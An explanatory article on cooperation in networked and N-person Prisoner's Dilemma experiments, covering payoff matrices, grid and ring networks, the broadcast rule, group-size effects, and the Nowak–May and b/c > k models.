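# Cooperation in the N-Person and Networked Prisoner's Dilemma: What Experiments on Grids and Other Networks Show

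## The two-player game and the networks it is played on

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Game theorists use it to model situations where self-interest gets in the way of a common good, such as military rivals setting arms budgets or competing firms setting prices. In the networked version, many people play at once, each with a handful of neighbours. Since the early 1990s, theorists have argued that this arrangement can sustain cooperation, and experimenters have tested the idea by putting people on networks, sometimes more than six hundred at a time.

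### Four payoffs

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they go to prison with early parole, and if both keep silent, they get a token sentence. Silence is the cooperative move and confession is defection.

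A player who defects on a cooperator earns T (temptation), two cooperators each earn R (reward), two defectors each earn P (punishment), and a player who cooperates with a defector earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The payoffs in the table below come from an experiment that researchers name after Plön, the German town where its organisers worked. *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* (Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro et al., 2014) lists them alongside those of two Spanish experiments. Each cell shows what the player on the left earns.

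| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **Player defects** | 4 (T) | 1 (P) |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore the better reply to either move. But if both players defect, they earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. A player who switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody gains by changing only their own move.

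The game described above is the strict Prisoner's Dilemma. In the weak version, P equals S, so a player who faces a defector earns the same either way. The Madrid experiment described in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) paid 10 euro cents for T, 7 for R and nothing for P or S. Defecting is still never worse than cooperating, and it is better against a cooperator, so the dilemma remains. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues describe the weak game as having greed without fear, and they expect people to cooperate more in it. Cooperation rates from Madrid and Plön are therefore not quite comparable.

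Computer models mostly use the weak game too, usually with b as the only adjustable number, so that T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, as in *Evolutionary games and spatial periodicity* (2022). Here b is the temptation, but the same letter is also used with a different meaning.

### Benefit and cost

Many experimenters describe the game in terms of giving. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the other player receives a larger benefit b. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* calls this version by its common name, the donation game. Its payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so it is a strict Prisoner's Dilemma.

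The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is the benefit a cooperative act provides for each unit the cooperator gives up. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) had cooperators pay 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, for ratios of 2, 4 and 6. Because b and c are per neighbour, a participant with four neighbours paid 40 points to cooperate. The Plön payoffs have the same structure, with b = 3, c = 1 and a ratio of 3. These values give payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and adding 1 to each produces the 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the matrix above.

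A game has a single b/c ratio only if cooperating costs the same against a cooperator as against a defector, that is, if T − R equals P − S. In Madrid, T − R was 3 cents and P − S was zero. For such games, Rand and colleagues use a substitute from evolutionary theory, Q\* = (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which equals b/c when the game has a single cost. For the Madrid payoffs, Q\* is 17/3, or about 5.67.

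### Playing more than once

A player who meets the same partner repeatedly can respond to a defection in later rounds, and this may make cooperation worthwhile even for someone who cares only about their own earnings. In theory, whether it does depends on what the players know about when the game will end. Suppose both know that it lasts exactly fifty rounds. No later round follows the fiftieth, so both defect in it. In round forty-nine, both know that the other will defect in the next round whatever happens now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, leads them to defect in every earlier round.

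Suppose instead that the game continues with probability p after every round, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. If both keep cooperating, each earns R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − p). A player who defects now earns T once and P in every later round, for an expected total of T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). This threshold is one third for the Plön payoffs and c/b for the donation game, so when b is large relative to c, even a fairly short expected game is enough. Repeated games usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game goes on.

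Real players do not follow backward induction closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little difference between behaviour in long games of fixed length and in games of uncertain length, apart from the last few rounds. Experimenters still try to keep the end uncertain, because those last rounds would otherwise distort the data. In Madrid they drew the number of rounds at random between 40 and 60. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* reports a control group in which each pair stayed together for another round with probability 5/6, and participants knew that the session would stop between rounds 60 and 80. In theory, backward induction still applies when players know the maximum number of rounds, but the way people play long fixed-length games suggests that few of them think that far ahead.

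Repetition can produce a lot of cooperation between two people when the terms are good. In one treatment of an experiment in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, participants could give up 2 points to give their partner 4 in each round. The game lasted at least twenty rounds and then ended at random. Participants cooperated 78.6% of the time, while groups on networks have mostly cooperated far less.

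### Grids, rings and other networks

A network consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Here each node is a player, and an edge joins two players, called neighbours, who play the game with each other. A player's degree, k, is their number of neighbours. In almost all the experiments, a player makes one choice per round, which applies to every neighbour.

Theorists have studied the square grid more than any other network. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007), a review of the models, gives its two usual forms. In the von Neumann neighbourhood a player's neighbours are the four nearest cells, and in the Moore neighbourhood they are all eight surrounding cells. Players at the border would otherwise have fewer neighbours, so experimenters join the left edge of the grid to the right edge and the top to the bottom. This makes the grid a torus, the surface of a ring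 doughnut, on which all positions are equivalent. The participants sit at computers, and their places on the grid exist only in the software.

Some papers swap the names "Moore" and "von Neumann", so the number of neighbours is a safer guide than the name. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (Jung and Hoey, 2017), which simulated artificial players on a 13 × 13 grid, defines Moore as the four cardinal neighbours and von Neumann as the eight with diagonals. But it also reports that its "Moore" grid was about as dense as a random network with an average degree of 8.48, which would fit eight neighbours, not four.

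On a ring, each player is connected to the nearest k/2 players on either side. Rand and colleagues used rings with k = 2, 4 and 6. To build a random network, often called an Erdős–Rényi network, researchers add edges between randomly chosen pairs of players until the network reaches a chosen average degree. Degrees vary but stay fairly near the average. In a heterogeneous network, a few players have many neighbours and most have few. Theorists often build one by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to connect to nodes that already have many connections, so early nodes become hubs. In an experiment in Zaragoza, 604 people played on a heterogeneous network whose degrees ranged from 2 to 16.

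Networks with the same degree can still differ in their clustering coefficient, the share of pairs among a player's neighbours who are themselves connected. On the grid with four neighbours it is zero, because the cells above, below, left and right of a player do not border each other. On the grid with eight neighbours, 12 of the 28 pairs are connected, so it is 3/7. It is 1/2 on a ring with k = 4 and 1 in a fully connected group. An experiment that compared only the two grids could not separate the effects of degree and clustering, because both change between them.

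In this literature, "clustering" also has a second meaning, that cooperators sit next to other cooperators. This describes behaviour, and "assortment" is a better word for it. The hypothesis of network reciprocity connects the two meanings: a fixed network raises cooperation because cooperators form clusters and benefit one another. If clusters have this effect, the size of the network could also matter. The Plön grid had sixteen positions, so a player's four neighbours made up a quarter of the population and a cluster had little room to grow. The Madrid grid had 169 positions and the Zaragoza grid had 625.

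### Why a test needs a shuffled control

If 40% of the people on a grid cooperate, a researcher cannot conclude anything about the grid's effect from that figure alone, because people cooperate at some rate in almost any version of the game. The researcher needs a comparison in which everything except the network stays the same.

The standard solution is the shuffled control, or well-mixed treatment, in which the computer moves all players to new random positions before every round. The number of neighbours and the payoffs stay the same, but no neighbourhood lasts long enough for a cluster to form. Szabó and Fáth point out that in models of large populations, drawing new partners each round produces the same behaviour as having no population structure. This holds only roughly in a small population, where neighbours can meet again by chance. On a shuffled grid of sixteen players with four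 neighbours each, a player's neighbour has a 4 in 15 chance of being their neighbour again in the next round. In Madrid, where each player had eight neighbours among 168 others, that chance was about 5%.

Shuffling prevents clusters, but it also prevents players from rewarding or punishing the same people over time. Such rewards and punishments are an ordinary effect of repeated play and would work between two players with no network. If cooperation is higher on the fixed network than in the shuffled control, either clusters or repeated play could be the reason. If cooperation is the same in both, the simplest reading is that neither made much difference.

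It also matters whether the same people play on the fixed grid and in the shuffled control. In the Plön experiment, fifteen groups of sixteen played on a fixed grid, and ten groups of different people played the shuffled version (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012, *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments...*). Recruiting a second set of 169 people for Madrid would have been expensive and hard to organise, so the same volunteers played on a fixed grid, then shuffled, then on a fixed grid again with different neighbours. More than half cooperated at the start of the first fixed phase, but only 32% did at the start of the second, under the same rules. Comparing the first fixed phase with the shuffled phase therefore means comparing beginners with experienced players, and some of the difference has nothing to do with the network. The Zaragoza experiment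 had the same weakness, which Grujić and colleagues thought serious enough to leave the control treatments out of their 2014 comparison and compare only the fixed grids.

Even a clean control shows only whether lasting neighbours make a difference. To find out whether a grid supports more cooperation than a ring, or a heterogeneous network more than either, experimenters have to compare several fixed networks with the same payoffs and, ideally, the same average degree. Both kinds of comparison test whether it matters who is connected to whom when the game and the number of neighbours stay the same.

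## One choice for all neighbours: how the game is extended to many players

In the grid experiments in Plön, Madrid and Zaragoza, participants made one choice per round that applied to every neighbour, instead of choosing separately for each one. The software then added up the payoffs from the separate two-player games. Jung and Hoey call this the Broadcast model. Defection is still the better reply, but players can no longer reward or punish neighbours individually.

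### Adding up the payoffs

Take a player with k neighbours, m of whom cooperate in a given round. If the player cooperates, the games with the m cooperators bring in R each, and the games with the other k − m neighbours bring in S each. If the player defects, the same games bring in T and P. The totals for the round are:

- Cooperator: mR + (k − m)S
- Defector: mT + (k − m)P

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the player's gain from defecting:

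m(T − R) + (k − m)(P − S)

Neither m nor k − m can be negative. T − R is positive in every Prisoner's Dilemma, while P − S is positive in the strict version and zero in the weak one. The gain from defecting is therefore always positive in the strict game. In the weak game it is positive unless every neighbour defects, in which case it is zero.

On the Plön grid each player had four neighbours, and the payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. A player's earnings in one round were:

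| Cooperating neighbours (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Player defects | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Gain from defecting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The Zaragoza grid also had four neighbours per player, but its payoffs were R = 7, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 0:

| Cooperating neighbours (m) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
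| Player defects | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Gain from defecting | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Both tables describe a dilemma. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 12 in Plön and 28 in Zaragoza. If everyone defects, each earns 4 in Plön and nothing in Zaragoza.

In Plön a cooperator always gives up 4 points, one per neighbour, and each neighbour gets 3 more points as a result. In Zaragoza the cost of cooperating rises with the number of neighbours who cooperate, from nothing when they all defect to 12 points when they all cooperate. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation*, which reanalyses the Madrid data, explains that the organisers there chose a weak game because they wanted more cooperation than a strict one would produce.

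Within any column of these tables, where both players have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the defector earns at least as much as the cooperator. But a cooperator can earn more than a defector elsewhere on the grid who has fewer cooperating neighbours. In Plön, the cooperator needed at least two more. For example, a cooperator with four earned 12, and a defector with two earned 10. In Zaragoza, one more was enough, except that a cooperator with four earned 28 and a defector with three earned 30. The idea that networks help cooperators depends on such comparisons between players in different places.

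Because the payoffs from each neighbour are added together, players with more neighbours have more at stake. With the Zaragoza payoffs, a defector can earn at most 20 in a round with two neighbours and at most 160 with sixteen.

### Two payoff curves

Social scientists had worked out how to extend the dilemma to many people well before anyone ran these experiments. The economist Thomas Schelling took his first example from ice hockey, where many players went without helmets because the others did, although some said they would wear one if the league required it of everybody. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined a multiperson Prisoner's Dilemma by four conditions:

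- Everyone faces the same either-or choice with the same payoffs.
- Everyone has one choice that is better for them whatever the others do.
- Everyone is better off the more of the others choose against their own interest.
- There is some number of people, greater than one, who would do better by all cooperating than if everyone defected, even if nobody else joined them.

Schelling then drew two curves, one showing a person's payoff from cooperating and the other the payoff from defecting, each plotted against the number of other people who cooperate. Both curves rise as more people cooperate, and the defection curve is always higher. However, each person's payoff is higher when everyone cooperates than when nobody does.

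The middle rows of the two tables plot as curves of this type. The Plön lines are straight and parallel, 4 points apart. The Zaragoza lines are also straight, but they start together at zero and spread apart, so the temptation to defect is largest when the most neighbours cooperate. Schelling's sketches include this widening pattern, although he left open whether a game still counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma if the two choices tie at one end.

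The psychologist Robyn Dawes put the same idea into two inequalities in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). When m people in a group of N cooperate, each defector gets a payoff of D(m) and each cooperator gets C(m). The group is in a social dilemma if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m and D(0) < C(N). The first inequality compares m with m + 1 because a person who switches to cooperation adds one to the number of cooperators.

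One of Dawes's examples, the "give some" game, is almost the Plön game. Each of five players either keeps $8 or gives $3 to each of the other four. Someone who gives earns $0, $3, $6, $9 or $12, depending on how many of the others give, and a cooperator in Plön earns the same numbers of points. Someone who keeps earns $8, $11, $14, $17 or $20, so defecting earns $8 more than cooperating, compared with 4 points more in Plön.

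The resemblance follows from a theorem that Henry Hamburger proved in 1973. *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making* (Dawes, 1974) gives a version of the proof. If both payoff curves are straight lines, the N-person game is identical to one in which each player makes a single choice and plays it in a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others. One direction of the proof is the sum at the start of this section, with N − 1 opponents in place of k neighbours. For the other direction, Dawes calculates the four two-player payoffs from the slopes and starting points of the two lines. For the "give some" game, the payoffs for each pair are T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. A player who keeps while only one of the other four gives should then earn 5 + 3 × 2 = 11, which matches Dawes's table.

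The two lines are parallel only if T − R equals P − S, the condition for a game to have a single benefit-to-cost ratio. Dawes calls such games separable.

Under the broadcast rule, each player therefore plays an ordinary N-person dilemma with their own neighbours. The payoff lines are straight, so each additional cooperating neighbour is worth as much as the one before. This leaves out dilemmas in which the benefits of cooperation level off. One of Schelling's sketches, for example, resembles a scheme to reduce traffic by rationing car use, in which slightly over half the population produces most of the benefit by taking part.

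### The smallest group that gains by cooperating

Schelling thought that the most informative number in such a game was the size of the smallest group that could gain by cooperating while everyone else defected. He called it k, but here that letter already stands for degree, so call it s. In a closed group of n people who all play each other under the broadcast rule, each of the s cooperators meets s − 1 cooperators and n − s defectors. They do better than under universal defection if

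(s − 1)R + (n − s)S > (n − 1)P

which rearranges to

(s − 1)/(n − 1) > (P − S)/(R − S)

For the donation game, in which a cooperator pays c to give b, the right-hand side is c/b. A cooperator therefore earns more than if everyone defected when the share of cooperators among the people they play with exceeds the cost-to-benefit ratio. With the Plön payoffs, this share must exceed one third. In a closed group of five, two cooperators would earn 3 points each, less than the 4 they would get if everyone defected, while three cooperators would earn 6 each. In the "give some" game, the pairwise payoffs raise the required share to two thirds, so four of the five must give to earn more than under full defection ($9 each instead of $8). With the Zaragoza payoffs, the right-hand side is zero, and two cooperators are enough in a group of any size.

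The number s is how many people would have to keep an agreement for it to be worth making, but reaching s does not solve the dilemma. When three people in the group of five cooperate, the two defectors earn 13 each, and any one of the three cooperators could earn 10 by switching to defection. Schelling described the members of such a coalition as resentful of the free riders, who profit more.

### The link to public goods games

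In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Economists have run many experiments with this game, which is closely related to the broadcast game.

Suppose each of five people starts with 4 points and can pay 7 more into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 15/7 and shares equally among all five. Each payment of 7 then becomes 15 points, or 3 for each member. The person who paid loses a net 4 points, and the other four gain 3 each. These are the Plön payoffs for a closed group of five.

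Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, give a general way to translate the two-player game into one with n players. Relative to what each player earns if all defect, a defector receives T − P from each cooperator, while a cooperator receives R − S from each other cooperator and pays a fixed cost of (P − S)(n − 1). In a standard public goods game, cooperators and defectors benefit equally from a contribution, so T − P equals R − S, which is equivalent to Dawes's condition for parallel payoff lines.

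With the Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs, cooperating has no fixed cost, but a cooperator gets only 7 from each other cooperator, while a defector gets 10. These experiments therefore used a generalised form of the public goods game, and their results need not match those of the standard one.

### Closed groups and overlapping neighbourhoods

Schelling's curves assume that only the number of cooperators matters, not who or where they are. He gave an example of a situation this leaves out. Everyone needs 100 watts to read by, everyone has a 60-watt bulb, and a neighbour's bulb is worth half as much as one's own. If people sit in a circle with all the lights on, each has 120 watts and can read. If they sit in a line, the person at each end has only 90 watts and turns the light off. The next person is then short as well and does the same, and so on until all the lights are off.

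In a closed group of five, everyone plays with everyone else, so all the defectors earn the same amount. On a grid where each player has four neighbours, each of those neighbours also has four neighbours, and two adjacent players have none in common. On a grid with eight neighbours per player, two players side by side share four neighbours, and two who touch diagonally share two. On both grids, a player's earnings depend on who cooperates nearby, so two grids with the same number of cooperators can pay out very differently.

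Suppose eight of the sixteen players on the Plön grid cooperate. If cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every cooperator has four defecting neighbours and earns 0, while every defector has four cooperating neighbours and earns 16. If the cooperators instead fill two adjacent rows, each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 9, while each defector has one and earns 7. The arrangement changes how the points are divided but not the total, which is 128 in both cases, because with these payoffs each cooperator gives up 4 points and adds 12 to the neighbours' earnings regardless of position. Defection is still the better reply in the second arrangement, since a cooperator who switched would earn 13 instead of 9.

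The smallest group that can gain by cooperating is also larger on the grid than in a closed group. With the Plön payoffs, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to earn more than 4. In a closed group, three cooperators are enough, because each has the other two as neighbours. On the grid with four neighbours, no three players are all adjacent to one another, so it takes four, for instance in a two-by-two block. Each of them earns 6, while the defectors who border the block earn 7.

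Experiments on the size of closed groups are therefore an imperfect guide to what happens when players on a network have more neighbours, as Grujić and colleagues warn in their 2014 comparison.

### What a single choice takes away

In the two-player game, a player can answer a defection by defecting in the next round without hurting anyone else. This is impossible under the broadcast rule. Suppose a player on the Plön grid has three cooperating neighbours and one who defects. If the player retaliates by defecting, each neighbour loses 3 points, so the three cooperators lose 9 of the 12 points. If those cooperators then retaliate too, they will hurt their own other neighbours.

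Retaliation also deters defection less on the grid. In the two-player version of the Plön game, a player gains 1 point per round by defecting, and a partner who retaliates takes away 3. On the grid, a defector gains 4 points per round, but each neighbour who retaliates still takes away only 3. Defection therefore loses points overall only if at least two of the four neighbours retaliate for as long as it lasts. These neighbours don't play with each other, and each sees only the players around them, so they have no easy way to coordinate.

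Dawes had made a more general version of this argument in 1980, when he set aside the many experiments on repeated two-player games as a poor guide to larger dilemmas. He gave three reasons. With two players, all the harm from a defection falls on one person, but in most social dilemmas it spreads over many. Each of the two players also knows for certain what the other did, whereas a defector in a crowd can be anonymous. Finally, each can try to shape the other's behaviour through rewards and punishments. Dawes cited Amnon Rapoport's argument that if players really can influence each other's later choices, the repeated two-player game is no longer a dilemma.

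The grid experiments fall between Dawes's two cases. A defection harmed four or eight people, and they knew who had defected because participants saw what each of their neighbours had chosen and earned. But participants could not respond to one neighbour in particular. Experiments that let players cut ties restore this ability, because players can leave a defector without harming anyone else.

Strategies that work well between two people are less effective when a player must make one choice for all neighbours. A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's previous move, but on a network there is no single partner to copy. Jung and Hoey report that in simulated networks, plain tit-for-tat leads within a few rounds to either everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

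### From two players to three and more

Players can no longer single out a partner once a group grows from two to three, so if that ability matters, cooperation should drop at that point. Grujić, Eke and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Three is a crowd in iterated prisoner's dilemmas*, using repeated games in groups of two, three, four and five. Cooperation in pairs fell at first, then rose above 80%. Larger groups showed no such recovery. Discussing this experiment in the 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues add that group size made no difference to behaviour once there were three or more players.

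The experiment also suggests that the people in large groups were not different or more selfish players. Participants differed a lot in how ready they were to cooperate initially, but they were similarly willing to return cooperation. Their choices depended on the previous round, and earlier rounds had no significant further effect. Two people who return each other's cooperation can recover from a bad start. But in a group of four, a player who is willing to return cooperation may face two cooperators and one defector, and must answer all three with the same move.

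Other experiments suggest that losing the ability to punish is not the whole explanation. In *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, participants recruited online played just once, either in pairs or in groups of eleven, with a benefit of $0.30 and a cost of $0.10 in both conditions. Fewer people cooperated in the groups of eleven. The study had 153 participants, and the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.04). If the effect is real, losing the ability to punish cannot have caused it, because nobody can retaliate in a game that lasts one round.

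Larger groups also seem to cooperate less even among groups of more than two. In *Group Size and Cooperation*, Hamburger, Guyer and Fox (1975) compared groups of three with groups of seven, setting the payoffs so that players in both had the same expected monetary alternatives. The groups of three were markedly more cooperative. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that increasing group size beyond three has no effect.

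*Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) offers another explanation, based on an experiment in which people played repeated games in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. A player's payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated, so it was the broadcast payoff divided by the number of partners. A lone defector therefore earned the same in a group of nine as in a pair, and so did a lone cooperator. In theory, the minimum chance of the game continuing that made cooperation worthwhile for selfish players was then the same at every group size, so any difference in cooperation between the groups had to come from something else.

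Cooperation still fell as the groups grew. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute this to strategic uncertainty, the risk of cooperating without knowing what the others will do. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of a repeated game, so players have to guess which one the others expect. If each of the others cooperates with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them cooperate is 80% with one partner, 41% with four and 17% with eight.

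Their experiment differs from the grid experiments in two ways that affect how far the explanation applies to grids. Participants could change their move at any moment during a game that lasted a minute on average, and in groups of more than two they saw how many people were cooperating but not who had defected. On a grid, players know which neighbour defected but cannot respond to that neighbour alone.

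Larger groups do not always cooperate less in public goods games. Martínez-Martínez and Normann describe a comparison by Nosenzo and colleagues of groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when each contribution brought every member a low return, and less when the return was high. The effect of an extra member on cooperation depends on whether the experimenter keeps the benefit per person or the benefit for the whole group constant. Under the broadcast rule on a network, each additional neighbour adds another game with its own cost and benefit, so both amounts grow but their ratio stays the same.

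### Experiments with a separate choice for each partner

The most direct way to test the effect of the broadcast rule is to let people choose separately for each neighbour. A few experiments have done this, usually with two partners per player. In one, reviewed in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Angelovski and colleagues arranged participants in a circle. Each participant played a two-person public goods game with each of their two neighbours and chose the two contributions separately. One game gave a higher return than the other. In three control conditions, both games gave the same return, which was the high one, the low one or the average of the two.

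When the two games had unequal returns, participants cooperated as much as in the control where both games had the high return, so the better game apparently raised contributions in the worse one. Participants' contributions to their two neighbours were also correlated, even though they were free to treat each neighbour independently.

*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* also reports an experiment by Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe. A control group played a single repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with either a high or a low benefit. Other participants played two at the same time, one of each kind, either with the same partner in both games or with a different partner in each. Those with different partners were in groups of four linked in a ring, although the experiment was not about networks. Among participants who played two games, average cooperation was the same with one partner as with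 two. Laferrière and colleagues found the same thing in a similar experiment, in which the two games differed only in the temptation and the sucker's payoff.

These results contrast with "Three is a crowd", in which moving from one partner to two under a single choice prevented the recovery seen in pairs. Together they suggest that having several partners harms cooperation less than having to make one choice for all of them. But the comparison is indirect, because payoffs and participants differed between the experiments, and those with separate choices compared two games with one person to two games with two people. In none of them did some participants make a single choice for both partners while others made two, which would isolate the effect of the rule.

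A model by Reiter and colleagues gives a similar result. Its simulated players sit on a network and play a separate repeated game with each neighbour, responding only to what that neighbour did last. The model then adds "crosstalk", in which a player who means to defect against one neighbour sometimes defects against another by mistake, and the same can happen with cooperation. More crosstalk makes it harder for cooperation to evolve. The broadcast rule resembles crosstalk at its maximum, since every response to one neighbour also reaches all the others.

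## Why models predicted that networks would help

Eight cooperators on the Plön grid earn more if they fill two adjacent rows than if they alternate with defectors. If players copy whoever is doing well, the arrangement can also determine how many people cooperate later.

Suppose that after each round every player copies the move of whoever earned the most among themselves and their four neighbours. In the alternating pattern, each cooperator borders only defectors, who earn more, so all eight cooperators switch and nobody cooperates again. With the two full rows, each defector borders a cooperator who earns more, so all eight defectors switch and the whole grid cooperates from then on.

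### Imitate-the-best on a grid

In 1992, the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model built on this rule, imitate-the-best. Standard evolutionary models had assumed that everyone meets everyone else equally often. In that case, defectors always earn more than cooperators and eventually replace them. Nowak and May put their players on a square grid, where cooperators survived by forming clusters.

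*Spatial Games*, a textbook chapter (Nowak, 2006), describes the model. Each cell of the grid holds a player who either always cooperates or always defects. The players play all their neighbours and add up the payoffs. Then they all switch at once to the strategy of the highest earner nearby, or keep their own if they earned most themselves, with no randomness in the process. The players don't remember earlier rounds, return favours or think ahead, so any cooperation that survives cannot come from reciprocity. Biologists can read the copying as reproduction, with the offspring of a successful neighbour taking over the cell.

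The Zaragoza payoffs (R = 7, S = 0, T = 10, P = 0) and four neighbours per player make a convenient example. Imagine a straight border, with only cooperators on one side and only defectors on the other:

| | Cooperator behind the border | Cooperator at the border | Defector at the border | Defector behind the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Earnings | 28 | 21 | 10 | 0 |

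The defector at the border sees a neighbour earning 21 and switches to cooperation. The cooperator at the border sees a defector earning 10 and another cooperator earning 28, and keeps cooperating. The border therefore moves one row per round in the cooperators' favour. A cooperator at the border would earn 30 instead of 21 by defecting, but players who only copy their neighbours never discover this.

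A lone defector among cooperators does much better. It earns 40 while its four neighbours earn 21 each, so all four copy it. The four new defectors then earn 30 each, more than the 28 that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns, so defection keeps spreading. On a large grid the number of defectors grows from 1 to 5, 13, 25 and then 37 in successive rounds. In the following round eight of them switch back, because they earn 20 each and border a cooperator who earns 21. Defectors keep spreading at the corners of their territory, while cooperators start to regain ground along its sides.

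Cooperation can't spread from a single player. A lone cooperator earns nothing, sees defectors earning 10 and switches. Cooperators in a two-by-two block earn 14 each, more than the 10 earned by the defectors next to them, and the block grows to twelve players in one round. With the Plön payoffs, the same block disappears immediately because the defectors beside it earn slightly more than its members.

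Nowak's chapter mostly uses eight neighbours and varies only b, the temptation to defect, with R = 1 and the other two payoffs at or near zero. At a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while a defector has three and earns 3b, so cooperators advance along the border if b is below 5/3. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors touches five cooperators and earns 5b. If b is above 8/5, this is more than the 8 earned by a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. Between 8/5 and 5/3, both kinds of cluster can grow. In simulations on a 100 by 100 grid, the pattern in this range never settled, but the share of cooperators stayed close to 30%. Cooperators dominate below 8/5 and defectors dominate above 5/3, although in both cases the final share depends heavily on the starting arrangement.

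The Madrid and Zaragoza payoffs correspond to b = 10/7, or about 1.43. Under imitate-the-best, a lone defector on Madrid's eight-neighbour grid would grow into a three-by-three block and stop there. With four neighbours, as in Zaragoza, the mixture of cooperators and defectors keeps changing when b is between 4/3 and 3/2, which includes 10/7. Imitate-the-best would therefore have predicted plenty of cooperation in Madrid and a shifting mixture in Zaragoza.

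These results depend on the shape of the borders between cooperators and defectors. In EvoLudo, a set of online simulations by the mathematician Christoph Hauert, clusters of cooperators expand along straight borders but are vulnerable along ragged ones. Nowak adds that randomness in who copies whom makes borders ragged and so favours defectors, though the two strategies can usually still coexist for a very long time.

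### The b/c > k rule

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses the name network reciprocity for this effect on any network, not only on grids. Theorists needed a way to predict which networks would produce it, because simulating each one takes time and the number of possible arrangements makes exact calculation nearly impossible.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), found that selection favours cooperation approximately when the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds the number of neighbours (b/c > k). Their players also have fixed strategies, and they play the donation game, but only one player updates at a time. A randomly chosen player copies a neighbour's strategy, with better-earning neighbours somewhat more likely to be copied. Biologists call this death–birth updating, because one individual dies and a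 neighbour's offspring fills the empty place.

Since players can only copy strategies that already exist nearby, everyone ends up either cooperating or defecting. If payoffs had no influence, a single cooperator in a population of N would take over with probability 1/N. Ohtsuki and colleagues count cooperation as favoured if a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is above 1/N and a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is below 1/N.

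A ring on which each player has two neighbours shows where the rule comes from. One cooperator's descendants always form an unbroken stretch of the ring, so changes can happen only at its two ends. Suppose the cooperator at one end drops out. Its two neighbours, a cooperator and a defector, compete for the empty place. The cooperator gives up 2c and receives b from its other neighbour, who also cooperates. The defector receives nothing from its other neighbour, who also defects. The player who dropped out treated both competitors alike, so its effect on their payoffs cancels. The cooperator has the better chance if b − 2c > 0, or b/c > 2. If the defector next to the stretch drops out instead, the comparison is the same.

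With more neighbours, the stretch breaks into scattered clusters, but the logic is similar. Copying makes neighbours alike. When payoffs have only a weak influence, Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. With four neighbours and half the population cooperating, a cooperator has on average two cooperators among its other three neighbours, and a defector has one. The extra cooperating neighbour gives the cooperator a benefit of b, and helping all k neighbours costs it ck, so cooperators do better than defectors if b > ck. Cooperation is easier with fewer neighbours because the cost rises with each neighbour, while clustering always brings one extra benefit.

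Ohtsuki and colleagues compared the formula with simulations of rings, grids, random networks and heterogeneous networks, using 100 or 500 players and a million runs for each setting. The formula fitted well, and better with 500 players than with 100. It fitted least well on irregular networks with ten neighbours on average. In general, b/c > k was necessary but not quite sufficient.

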